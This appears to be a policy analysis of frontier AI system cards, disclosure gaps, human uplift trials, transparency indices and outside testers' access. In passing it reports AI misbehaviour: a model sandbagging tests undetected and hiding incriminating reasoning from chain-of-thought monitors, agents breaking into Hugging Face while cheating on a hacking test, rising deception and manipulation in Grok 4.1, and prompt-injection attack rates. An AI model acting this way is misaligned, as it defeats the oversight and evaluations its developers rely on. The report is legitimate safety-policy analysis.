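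Gemini 3.1 Pro followed on 19 February, and this time Google published a card. Gallagher infers that the Deep Think update had been running on this new model, and that the public had therefore used an unannounced frontier model for seven days. The timing makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. Even by Google's account, performance had risen sharply, and under the framework the size of the increase determines whether additional tests are needed, whatever the underlying model. If Google did run those tests, it kept its promise to evaluate the update, but it didn't publish the results.

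By contrast, Handy AI's newsletter *Model Drop* was wrong to claim that Google had published no safety card for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) is dated May 2026, and Google's list shows that it was last updated on 19 May. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* documentation gives the same date for the model's release, so the card must have been up by the end of launch day. The newsletter also criticised Google for not disclosing classifications under the Preparedness Framework, which is OpenAI's policy and doesn't apply to Google.

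### When should a release be exempt?

Developers give three main reasons for releasing a model without a card: it is experimental, it is not a frontier model, or it runs on a model they have already assessed. Each reason is sensible in principle, but the developer decides when it applies.

Google's list has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which the company released only as an experimental model, according to a footnote. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had "experimental" in its name at launch. A developer could publish a short provisional card with a preview and replace it later. The argument for waiting is that a preview may change before the final release, so its card would soon be out of date. This is less convincing because developers can revise their cards. Google says it may update its cards from time to time, and xAI revised one within a week.

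Who can use a model matters more than whether the company calls it a preview. A company that gives a preview to a few hundred testers under contract can limit the harm and withdraw the model. Once anyone can sign up, people can misuse an experimental model as easily as a finished one. The White House commitments called for reports on "significant model public releases", and a preview open to everybody is public in the ordinary sense of the word.

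The claim that a model is not at the frontier has better support in companies' promises, because the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than the existing frontier. OpenAI kept to the letter of those commitments if GPT-4.1 was not more powerful than that frontier. There is also a practical case for testing weaker models less, since a model that trails an already assessed one on every relevant test probably adds little new danger.

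But a model behind the frontier can still be dangerous. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, is a small, fast model that is less capable than the company's leading ones. Anthropic still treats it as able to give significant help to someone with a basic technical background who wants to make known chemical or biological weapons. Because the model is not at the frontier, Anthropic assessed this with automated tests alone, skipping the trials with human experts and participants that it uses for stronger models, and then published a system card. This seems a better way to handle lesser models because the testing is lighter and outsiders can still see the result.

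A model that does not advance the frontier can also carry more risk than the one it replaces. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model did not advance its capability frontier. The company rated the risk from misaligned behaviour as very low, but higher than for previous Sonnet models. If Anthropic had exempted Sonnet 5 from a system card as a non-frontier release, customers upgrading from an older Sonnet would not have known about the higher risk.

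xAI once exempted a model because of its purpose. Its August 2025 framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will state what it believes to be false when somebody pressures it to. According to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a score of 71.9%, and argued that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. She replies that the danger of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it can act on its own, as coding agents do. The dispute was about a deployment threshold, not a missing card, but it shows how a company can interpret a rule after seeing the result.

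The remaining cases are models that run on a model the developer has already assessed. Few people would want a full card each time a company lowers a price or makes a model respond faster. An addendum can be enough if it reports new results for whatever has changed. The decision should depend on how much the model's abilities have changed, which, as Deep Think showed, can't be inferred from a shared underlying model.

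Small updates can also add up to a large change. Google built Gemini 3.6 Flash on Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), and built 3.5 Flash on Gemini 3 Flash. All three have cards, but for the known limitations of 3.5 Flash, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Flash card. If a developer fully assessed one model and then released five updates, each scoring 20% higher than its predecessor on some dangerous skill, the fifth update would score about two and a half times as high as the assessed model, even if no single step looked alarming. To catch this, the developer would have to compare each update with the last fully assessed model instead of the previous update.

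### Nine Chinese developers

SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, has done the largest count of safety disclosures. According to The Indian Express, it reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. It found a published safety result tied to a specific model for 31 of them (3.6%). For nine (1.1%), the result was available at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813.

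The researchers counted only a figure or a substantive finding about a named model, on matters such as harmful output, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. They did not count a general statement that the company had trained or evaluated the model for safety. According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), SemiAnalysis did not extend a flagship's results to its other sizes and versions, and the total consists of 741 product models and 116 research models.

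Because of this last rule, 3.6% can't be compared with the shares in the table above. Suppose a developer releases a flagship and nine smaller versions, and publishes thorough tests of the flagship alone. Its share is 100% if only flagships count, but 10% if every release does. American developers would also score lower if every release counted. Google, for instance, has a single card for four Gemini 3.8 audio products. SemiAnalysis published no equivalent figure for American companies. It also warned against ranking the Chinese firms by their percentages, because the firms name and count their versions differently.

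The 2021 starting date also lowers the figure, because no developer had then promised to publish safety results for its models. Of the nine companies, only Z.ai and MiniMax later signed the Seoul commitments. Most of the other seven never made such a promise, so they didn't break one. Companies may also have run tests without publishing the results. DeepSeek, for example, says in a general document that it carries out safety evaluations and red-teaming.

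The firm also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests of dangerous capabilities covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. This finding compares flagship models with each other, so it avoids the problem of counting variants, and it shows that the leading American developers have clearly done more. Free Systems includes cards for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, so the difference is as much in what the cards contain as in how many models have them.

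### From models to agents

A system card usually describes a model, but people increasingly use agents. An agent combines a model with tools, memory and permissions so that it can browse the web, write and run code, or buy things for its user. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 widely used agents. It recorded 45 pieces of information about each, using public sources and correspondence with developers through the end of 2025.

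The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four of the 30 agents studied had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 agents and no third-party testing data for 23. The researchers judged 13 agents to have frontier levels of autonomy, and only four of those came with any safety evaluation of the agent itself. Disclosure was worst for agents that operate a web browser, which were also among the most autonomous. For these agents, 64% of the safety-related fields were empty, compared with 43% for chat agents.

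Leon Staufer, who led the study, says that many developers concentrate on the underlying language model and disclose little about the agent they build on top. Anthropic's results for Haiku 5.5 suggest that a card for the model isn't enough to cover the agent's main risks. Testers hid malicious instructions in material the model had to read and gave an attacker 15 attempts to take control. Against the same model, the attacker succeeded in 0.2% of coding cases but in 24.4% of cases where the model operated a computer through its screen. Someone who read only the coding figure would badly underestimate the risk of a browser agent.

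These figures come from a model's system card, so developers have begun to report tests of agent behaviour there even when the agent has no card of its own. The Index may understate what a careful reader can find out. But Anthropic ran most of these tests on the model without the extra protections in its products. Another company that builds on the same model may also add different tools and use weaker safeguards, and the model's developer can't describe that company's product.

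*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), the first edition of the Index, had already found limited information on agents' safety. There was never a strong norm for agents, so this is not simply a decline. All four agents with their own cards come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which were already publishing cards for their models. Outside China, almost every agent in the Index runs on a model from one of those three companies, but the other firms that build agents have mostly not adopted the practice. The Cambridge team singles out Perplexity's browser Comet as one of the most autonomous browser agents and one of the least transparent. Perplexity signed none of the commitments made at the White House, Bletchley or Seoul.

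## Do system cards still tell readers as much as they did?

System cards from the leading developers cover more risks than they did in 2023 and contain far more test results. But readers often can't use those results to check a company's conclusions, because the company has left out how it ran the tests or has based its decision on something else. Controlled trials of whether a model helps people do dangerous biology have also become rare, though they are among the most direct evidence a card can contain.

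### Early and recent cards

*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compares eight documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. In GPT-4's card, OpenAI relied heavily on examples of harmful answers and warned that they couldn't show the full range of possible harms. Developers have since organised their cards around thresholds. They test for a dangerous capability, compare the result with a level defined in their safety framework, and explain which safeguards they have added. Samadi considers a card stronger when an outside reader can follow each of these steps, but finds that developers sometimes present scorecards with less humility than OpenAI showed in its caveats about GPT-4.

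Much of the evidence in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra's scores with those of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. One series of tests measures resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Sol resisted 96.23% of these attacks and Astra resisted 99.79%, so attacks succeeded about 18 times less often against Astra. OpenAI also goes beyond the twelve areas of risk in GPT-4's card by reporting how Astra treats users under 18, how it behaves as an agent, and which safeguards apply when OpenAI's own staff use it.

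Some of the new material is unflattering to OpenAI. Astra reasons in words before it answers, and OpenAI monitors this chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. The company found that Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on a test without being detected. OpenAI put this finding in the card's opening summary.

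OpenAI has also retired some tests. It dropped two sets of prompt-injection tests because recent models passed them nearly every time, and it had earlier replaced its standard tests of harmful requests with harder ones for the same reason. The harder tests distinguish better between current models, but OpenAI warns that their scores are generally not comparable with those in earlier cards. A reader can therefore see that Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol but can't trace a single measure back to 2023. The old tests would still reveal a later model getting worse, which is a reason to keep running a few of them.

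The loss of persuasion testing is harder to defend on those grounds. According to Samadi, persuasion was the tracked risk on which GPT-4o scored highest, which gave the model its overall rating of "medium". OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, and the Future of Life Institute found no tests of manipulation in the card for GPT-5.5. Other developers still found the subject relevant and testable. Anthropic reported manipulation tests for Claude Opus 4.7, with scenarios about suppressing votes and polarising a country. Google ran a study with human participants for Gemini 3.1 Pro and found it better at changing beliefs than a non-AI baseline.

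Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, from May 2025, is a good example of the threshold format. The company had not established that Opus 4 gave enough help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to require its stronger protections, known as ASL-3. But it couldn't rule this out, so it applied the protections as a precaution. Samadi praises the card for making uncertainty part of the decision, whereas other companies often mention it only as a closing qualification.

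The reasoning in one part of the Opus 4.7 card, from April 2026, is harder to check. Anthropic had to decide whether the model could automate AI research enough to trigger further requirements. According to the Future of Life Institute, it relied on two considerations. The company saw no sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress that it could attribute to AI, and the official responsible for its scaling policy judged that the model was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. The official drew on conversations with employees and observation of their work. Anthropic also published results from research tasks, but did not use them for the decision. Outsiders therefore cannot check the conclusion against the published scores, though an experienced official's judgement may well be more reliable than a benchmark on this question.

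Some reasoning has moved out of the cards. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", and referred readers to a separate risk report for the explanation. OpenAI published part of its assessment of Astra's hacking abilities in a post before launch and promised further details in the card. The post helped readers by giving them that part earlier.

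Google splits its safety reporting more than other developers do. For Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025, it published a short model card, a longer report on the tests under its Frontier Safety Framework, and a supplement on methods. Samadi argues that such a set can be clearer than one long report if readers can reliably find their way through it. The risk is that the card may circulate alone. Someone who reads only the card learns that the model reached no critical capability level, but not how Google defined those levels or tested for them. Three months later, Google published a card for Gemini 3.1 Pro and referred readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for more details about the evaluations.

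### Why length is a weak measure

The original model card proposal called for one or two pages. In July 2026, users on X listed the lengths of recent cards as 319 pages for Claude Fable 5, 77 for GPT-5.6 and 26 for Gemini 3. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive entry for the document, also gives 319 pages for the Claude Fable 5 card. The table below adds other lengths. Each minimum in the table is the last page that the Future of Life Institute cites from that document.

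| Document | Date | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 124 pages |
| Gemini 3 Pro, separate framework report | November 2025 | at least 15 pages |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | at least 4 pages |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | at least 8 pages |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | at least 117 pages |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | at least 38 pages |
| Muse Spark | 2026 | at least 70 pages |
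| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 319 pages |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 28,000 words |

Anthropic's cards have grown. The card for Fable 5 is more than two and a half times as long as the one for Claude 4, and each covers two models. Comparisons of length between companies are less reliable. OpenAI published Astra's card as a web page, for which Free Systems gives a word count, and within a month added appendices on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and an agent product called dots. A page count for Gemini depends on whether one includes the separate report and supplement.

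Long system cards also include material that has little to do with safety. Anthropic's card for Fable 5, for example, covers Vending-Bench, which tests how well a model runs a simulated vending machine business. The results may interest customers, but a developer could cut them without weakening its safety case. A very long card can also omit basic facts about the model. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the Fable 5 card as lengthy and lists the model's size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

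A short card can contain important bad news. In the few pages on Grok 4.1, xAI reported that both deception and manipulation had increased. But according to the Future of Life Institute, xAI assigned the model no risk level under its own framework and reported nothing on automated AI research. Readers get no indication of what xAI thought the increases meant for the release.

A more useful measure is whether a card's evidence supports its conclusions. Samadi compares the cards with draft guidance from NIST, the American standards agency, which divides the reporting of a benchmark into three stages: defining what it measures, running it, and analysing the results. Under the guidance, organisations should also state the intended use of the measurements and qualify their claims. OpenAI did this well in its card for o1, an early reasoning model. It explained that its tests set a lower bound on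 the risk, because better prompting, further training or more time might bring out more ability. It added that the version it tested might perform differently from the one it released. Without these two short caveats, a reader could mistake a failure to find a capability for evidence that the model lacks it.

Corrections make a card more useful too. Six days after publishing Astra's card, OpenAI clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training the model. The timing affects how much the scores mean, since a model may do well on a test that resembles its training and still behave badly elsewhere. In the same revision, the company replaced a confusing chart with examples of the model's reasoning. It later corrected Astra's results on a health benchmark after finding an error in the setup.

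### Trials with human participants

Most tests in a system card measure what a model does on its own, but a human uplift trial measures how much the model helps a person. Researchers randomly assign participants to two groups, give only one group the model, and compare how well each group completes a dangerous task or a harmless stand-in for it. The group without the model can usually use the internet, so the difference between the groups is the help the model provides beyond ordinary searching.

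Suppose 40 novices attempt a laboratory procedure, half of them with a model's help. Eight succeed with it and four without it. The model appears to have doubled the success rate, but with so few people, chance could easily explain the difference. A convincing trial may need many participants, as well as supervision and perhaps a laboratory.

OpenAI's March 2023 card for GPT-4 contained no such trial, only experts' reports that the model had shortened their research. In January 2024 the company published a randomised study of GPT-4, in which 100 biology experts and students worked on tasks related to biological threats, some with only the internet and others with the model as well. Other developers also ran controlled trials, and the Future of Life Institute checked which companies still ran them for the flagship models available by 3 June 2026. It found no mention of a randomised controlled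 trial from OpenAI since GPT-5's card in August 2025. Anthropic ran two trials for Claude Opus 4.6. One examined whether a model could serve as an "expert creative biologist". In the other, people with doctoral-level expertise tried to work out the steps for reconstructing a difficult virus. Anthropic ran neither kind for Opus 4.7, although it still listed uplift trials as part of its general process.

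Google's evidence came from a randomised trial that Panoplia Laboratories ran in a physical laboratory and that the Frontier Model Forum coordinated and helped to fund. The trial compared novices who had access to language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with novices who had only the internet. Google included preliminary results in its report on Gemini 3 Pro. It explained that such trials address the "disconnect between model evaluations and real-world risk", because written tests don't capture well the practical knowledge that laboratory work requires. The institute found no uplift trial in the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for the flagship models of the other six companies it graded.

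Developers ran other tests instead. For Opus 4.7, nine biologists and two chemists tried to get the model to help with weapons. They found it strong at combining published research but weak when a task needed a new approach, and overconfident about whether steps would work. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 included 350 unpublished questions on virology and 156 questions about protocols that had gone wrong. The company compared the model's scores on the second set with those of 12 people with doctorates. These tests are demanding, but they compare a model with experts. A model that outscores an expert at diagnosing a failed experiment may still be unable to guide a novice through one, particularly if the novice can't describe the problem accurately.

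The institute gives no reason for the missing trials. Cost, speed and scientific judgement are possible explanations, but the evidence for each is indirect.

Cost alone is unlikely to be decisive for companies of this size, especially as OpenAI already pays experts to set baselines for its written tests. But once 12 scientists have answered the questions, OpenAI can compare every later model with their results at little extra cost. A trial needs new participants for each model, because people who have already done the task are no longer a fair test, so its cost rises with the number of releases.

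That makes the pace of releases a more plausible explanation. OpenAI released four new versions between December 2025 and April 2026. If a trial takes two or three months from recruitment to analysis, the company will have replaced the model by the time it has the results. When Google reported on Gemini 3 Pro, it cited preliminary results from a trial of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A developer has to start the trial with an early version, delay the release, or accept that the results will describe an older model.

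Developers also have a reasonable scientific argument for skipping a trial whose result would not change their decision. OpenAI already treated GPT-5.5 as having "high" capability in biology, and Anthropic had already concluded that Opus 4.7 needed protections at least as strong as ASL-3, so a trial confirming the need for those safeguards would add little. Opus 4.7 was also less capable than Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had already assessed. Anthropic gave a similar reason for skipping such trials for Claude Haiku 5.5. This suggests that Anthropic has a policy of testing its most capable models more heavily, and the lack of a trial for Opus 4.7 doesn't prove that the company has stopped running them.

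The argument is weaker near the next threshold, where both companies had to decide whether their models could give more serious help, such as with new kinds of weapons. A trial can inform that decision, and Anthropic's "creative biologist" trial for Opus 4.6 seems to have addressed a similar question. OpenAI's gap also lasted through several flagship models in a row, so a recent trial of a stronger model can't explain all of it. Speed and the low value of confirming an existing safeguard probably both contributed. A sentence of explanation in the card would have let readers tell whether OpenAI had carefully decided against a trial or had missed it.

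### When a card relies on an earlier report

A developer that releases several related models a year has good reason not to repeat everything in each card. It can refer to an earlier document for its methods, its results, or both. Reusing the methods is usually sound if the developer runs the tests again and reports the new scores. Google did much of this for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Future of Life Institute notes that the new model was better than Gemini 3 Pro at hacking and research engineering tasks, and about the same at acting covertly. In hacking, it reached an alert threshold that Google sets below its critical level. Google also disclosed and described the changes it made to the model after the final round of tests.

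Reusing results requires more caution. The Panoplia trial tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google cited the trial in its report on Gemini 3 Pro, and the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro relies on that report, so its human evidence is two models old. If the newest model is more capable, the trial can at most suggest a minimum for how much it might help a novice, but can't show that the help remains below a dangerous level.

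Reusing an earlier model's assessment is more reasonable when that model is the stronger one. Anthropic did this in its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, noting that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, that it had already assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk, and that tests of Opus 5 had revealed no new concerning properties. Those tests make the argument much stronger than one based on the old report alone. But a model that is weaker overall can still be better at one dangerous skill, so the earlier model also has to be at least as capable at the skill being assessed.

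The way people use the new model also has to be similar. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic handled this carefully for Opus 4.7. Anthropic started with the six routes to catastrophe it had analysed for Mythos Preview. Because Opus 4.7 was going on general release, it added two more, through research at other AI developers and through use by major governments. It judged that the increase in ability since Opus 4.6 was too small to raise the risk meaningfully.

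An earlier assessment can also go out of date. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, less than two months after the July card for Opus 5, it rated alignment risk as "low" instead of "very low" because recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. That reason isn't specific to Fable 5.1, and may weaken the original Fable 5 rating, which the Opus 5 card relied on. Anyone using that card to judge Opus 5 would need to read the later documents as well. Developers could help by adding a dated note to every card that depends on a revised assessment.

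### Transparency scores over three editions

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build a model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and safeguards; and 36 concern its use and effects after release. Companies can earn points for disclosures in their transparency reports or other public documents, so the index is a broader measure than a comparison of system cards.

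| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers searched public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies submitted reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers gathered information on six |

The average fell by 17 points between the second and third editions, and Wan and colleagues conclude that earlier progress has reversed. Among the leading developers, OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, Google's by six and Anthropic's by five. Stanford University (2025) reports much larger falls for Meta, from 60 to 31, and the French developer Mistral, from 55 to 18.

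These figures are weak evidence that companies disclosed less, because a company that published exactly the same documents in both years could lose points. The third edition was the first to change the indicators. Of its 100 indicators, 55 are new, 36 are modified, split or merged versions of old ones, and nine are the same. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy so that a point would require useful information. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point for describing its model as capable of "text generation", but it now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

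The mix of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI entered the index for the first time and averaged roughly 22. The nine returning companies averaged about 49, and their drop from the previous average of 58 accounts for only around half of the overall fall. Participation also affects scores. In 2024, companies could earn points by revealing new information in the reports they submitted, and did so for 16.6 indicators on average. Anthropic and Mistral took part that year but submitted nothing for 2025, so the researchers had to find the two companies' disclosures themselves.

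Some developers have clearly stopped disclosing information they used to publish. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, though it was still among the three highest scorers in the new edition. Cases like this, in which a company stops answering a question it answered before, are better evidence of decline than the change in the average.

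The index is better evidence of what recent disclosures contain than of whether they have become more or less informative. Wan and colleagues find that companies tend to report a wide range of tests on their flagship models, but give outsiders too little detail to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. If the answers were in a model's training data, a high score may reflect memorization more than ability, and readers cannot correct for this.

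A developer earns a point for reproducibility only if it publishes the code and prompts for its tests. This standard is sensible for most subjects but difficult for dangerous capabilities. Detailed questions about making a pathogen could help someone misuse a model, and published questions could end up in the next model's training data. A company can therefore have good reasons to score zero, but it can still publish the number of questions, the scoring rules, the tools the model had and the result that would have triggered stronger safeguards.

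The five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a conspicuously low rank but have little incentive to stand out for openness. The top three companies, led by IBM, sell mainly to businesses. Business customers may demand more documentation before they buy, but the researchers also find that scores depend heavily on the effort a company puts into its report.

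The third edition assessed each company's flagship as of May 2025, so it doesn't cover the cards of 2026. This matters most for Meta, whose low score was for Llama 4. Meta's later report on Muse Spark is the most expansive single document in Samadi's comparison. In it, Meta describes the risk before and after safeguards, and acknowledges that without them the model probably reached its "high" category for chemical and biological risk. Readers can therefore see that Meta's decision to release the model depended on the safeguards, and can focus on how well Meta tested them.

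## Do outside testers still get enough time and access?

More organisations test the leading models before release than in 2023, and the best-equipped get fuller access than ARC had to GPT-4. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind report that no outside evaluator had continuous access to their early-2026 flagship models for more than three weeks. Both companies also have the final say on how the results appear in the system card. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let a few evaluators work inside the company, on very unequal terms.

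### From contract to publication

External testers usually sign a contract before they start. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with testers. Under these agreements, what testers learn from an unreleased model, including its answers, is confidential, and they need OpenAI's written approval to publish it. The terms of the agreement are also confidential. So when a tester publishes nothing, readers can't tell whether it found nothing or wasn't allowed to publish what it found.

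OpenAI says it reviews outside testers' drafts for confidentiality and accuracy. It has cleared detailed reports by METR, Apollo Research (which studies whether models scheme against their developers) and Irregular (which tests hacking ability). Lucas Sato of METR has listed the material cut from its GPT-5 report: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI. He said the cuts did not affect METR's conclusions or tone. He also thought such a review was reasonable for a report that METR had not intended as formal oversight.

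The company also chooses which version of the model testers get. An early checkpoint, a copy from partway through training, gives testers more time but may lack abilities the finished model has. ARC faced this problem with GPT-4. METR returned to the problem in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, which describes METR's early work with developers as informal pilots. OpenAI now gives some testers both early checkpoints and the version it expects to launch.

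OpenAI let the groups that tested GPT-5 for biological and hacking risks try it with and without safeguards. Google turns off the safety filters around Gemini for its testers, but the Future of Life Institute does not list a helpful-only version among what Google offers them. Testers may therefore still run into refusals that the model learned in training.

Testers looking for deception also need the model's chain of thought. A model that fails a task on purpose gives the same wrong answer as one that can't do it, and the chain of thought may be the only way to tell the two apart. OpenAI shares the chain of thought with evaluators who need it.

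OpenAI, Google and Meta allow outside testers more queries than ordinary customers, but still cap the number. The caps matter most for rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 attempts, a team limited to 1,000 attempts has less than a 10% chance of seeing it. The team would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance, and a popular product handles far more requests than that.

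Testers also need privacy, because a developer that keeps their questions may train its next model on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that both developers and testers need protection and explores cryptographic and hardware-based ways to provide it. Google says it does not log or keep testers' inputs and outputs, although some testers agree to share them. OpenAI offers the same on request, but can't always do so for new products.

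Finally, the company writes up the results for its system card. OpenAI either publishes excerpts agreed with the evaluator or writes a summary and asks the evaluator to check the facts. Google writes its own high-level summary. Even an accurate summary can understate a worrying result by giving it no more space than a reassuring one. Both companies pay testers, though some decline payment from OpenAI, and both say that payment never depends on the findings. But a tester that hopes to examine the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with its developer.

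### How long testers get

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 about seven months before releasing the model in March 2023. Outside testers therefore had the model for at most seven months or so, and any one of them may have had it for much less.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut its testing time. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, describes the cut as "months to days" for some models, but also says the newspaper reported a cut from "weeks" to "days". A second-hand summary is not enough to determine which is right, so it is reasonable to conclude only that testing became shorter, not by how much.

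OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model, in the same month. METR called its own published evaluation of the model "preliminary". OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had worked on testing with METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the American and British government institutes, and that outside assessors received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. Access to the final version removed one of the two limits on ARC's work, but it is of limited use if testers get it too late to do much with it.

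Later figures are more reliable. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), the longest continuous pre-release access OpenAI gave any outside evaluator for GPT-5, in August 2025, was more than two weeks but no more than three. OpenAI gave the same answer for GPT-5.5 in 2026, as did Google for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's maximum therefore didn't visibly shrink while it released several new versions.

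The companies reported these figures themselves, and the figures give the longest access that any evaluator had, so other evaluators may have had only days. The companies also answered in ranges, so if OpenAI had cut its maximum from 21 days to 15, its answer would be the same in both years.

In the summer of 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a hacking test. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later extended this to six. They had so much material to review in that time that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".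 This investigation took place after the incident, but a team that is short of time when testing a model before release must also choose between examining less and relying on tools it trusts less.

### Who tested which model

The Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026 sets out who tested each company's flagship before release, and on what terms.

| Company and model | Outside testers named | Longest continuous access | Fullest access to the model | Publication |
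|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AISI | Not given | Pre-release checkpoints, with chain of thought | By testers after company review; company summary |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, CAISI, UK AISI, individual red-teamers; METR on related risks, but not on GPT-5.5 directly | More than two weeks, up to three | Helpful-only model, with chain of thought where needed | Approval needed for pre-release results; not for tests of the released model |
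| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | More than two weeks, up to three | Safety filters off | Company summary |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Scale AI, Handshake AI, Apollo Research, Irregular, Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio, Frontier Design | Not given | Helpful-only model | Terms not given |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None specified in the card | – | – | – |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None commissioned | – | – | – |
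| DeepSeek, V4 | No public mention | – | – | – |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | No public mention | – | – | – |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | No public mention | – | – | – |

Five of the nine companies named no outside testers. One of them, Z.ai, said explicitly that it had commissioned no such tests. Outsiders may have tested the other four companies' models without being mentioned, but customers have no reason to assume so.

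The number of outside testers a developer names is a poor guide to the amount of testing. Meta has the longest list, but Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio and Frontier Design helped with biosecurity work that included threat modelling, designing experiments and interpreting results. That is useful, but it is closer to consulting on Meta's own assessment than to independent testing. Anthropic, which has the best overall grade in the index, named only UK AISI for Opus 4.7. UK AISI had access to the model's full reasoning and examined both its hacking skills and its alignment.

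Meta's outside tests finished before staff began using the model widely, but OpenAI's finished afterwards. If a model is likely to sabotage research or escape its controls, the danger begins when employees start using it, so OpenAI's tests finished too late to detect that danger beforehand. They could still inform the decision to release the model to the public.

The practice continued after the index's evidence cutoff in June. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July. Apollo compared it with recent OpenAI models and pre-release checkpoints and found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming.

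### Do more testers make up for less time?

Apart from individual experts, ARC was GPT-4's main outside tester. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI used five organisations, each with its own methods and specialists. Whether this strengthens the norm of outside testing depends on what the testers are trying to find out.

Six teams with two weeks each have 60 working days in total, the same as one team with twelve weeks. But if every team spends three days learning the system and adapting its tests, the six teams lose 18 days and the single team loses three. Some work also can't be divided between teams. A tester who finds something odd in the second week may need a third week to understand it, and a team studying a different subject, such as viruses, can't help.

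On the other hand, extra time does not give a team of hacking experts the knowledge to test for virology risks. If the tests are ready in advance, as with SecureBio's virology questions, two or three weeks is probably enough, and adding a specialist team covers a danger that no outside tester had examined. For this kind of test, having more testers has strengthened the norm.

Short access is a bigger problem for open-ended questions, such as whether a model behaves well only when it suspects a test. Apollo's conclusions about GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were both relative to earlier models. Testers can make such comparisons in a short time, but the results don't establish how dangerous any of the models is. Testers also need time and computing power to train a model further themselves, which ARC couldn't do either. The norm has become broader and, at OpenAI at least, testers get better access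 to the model, but the time they get is still better suited to questions they already know how to test.

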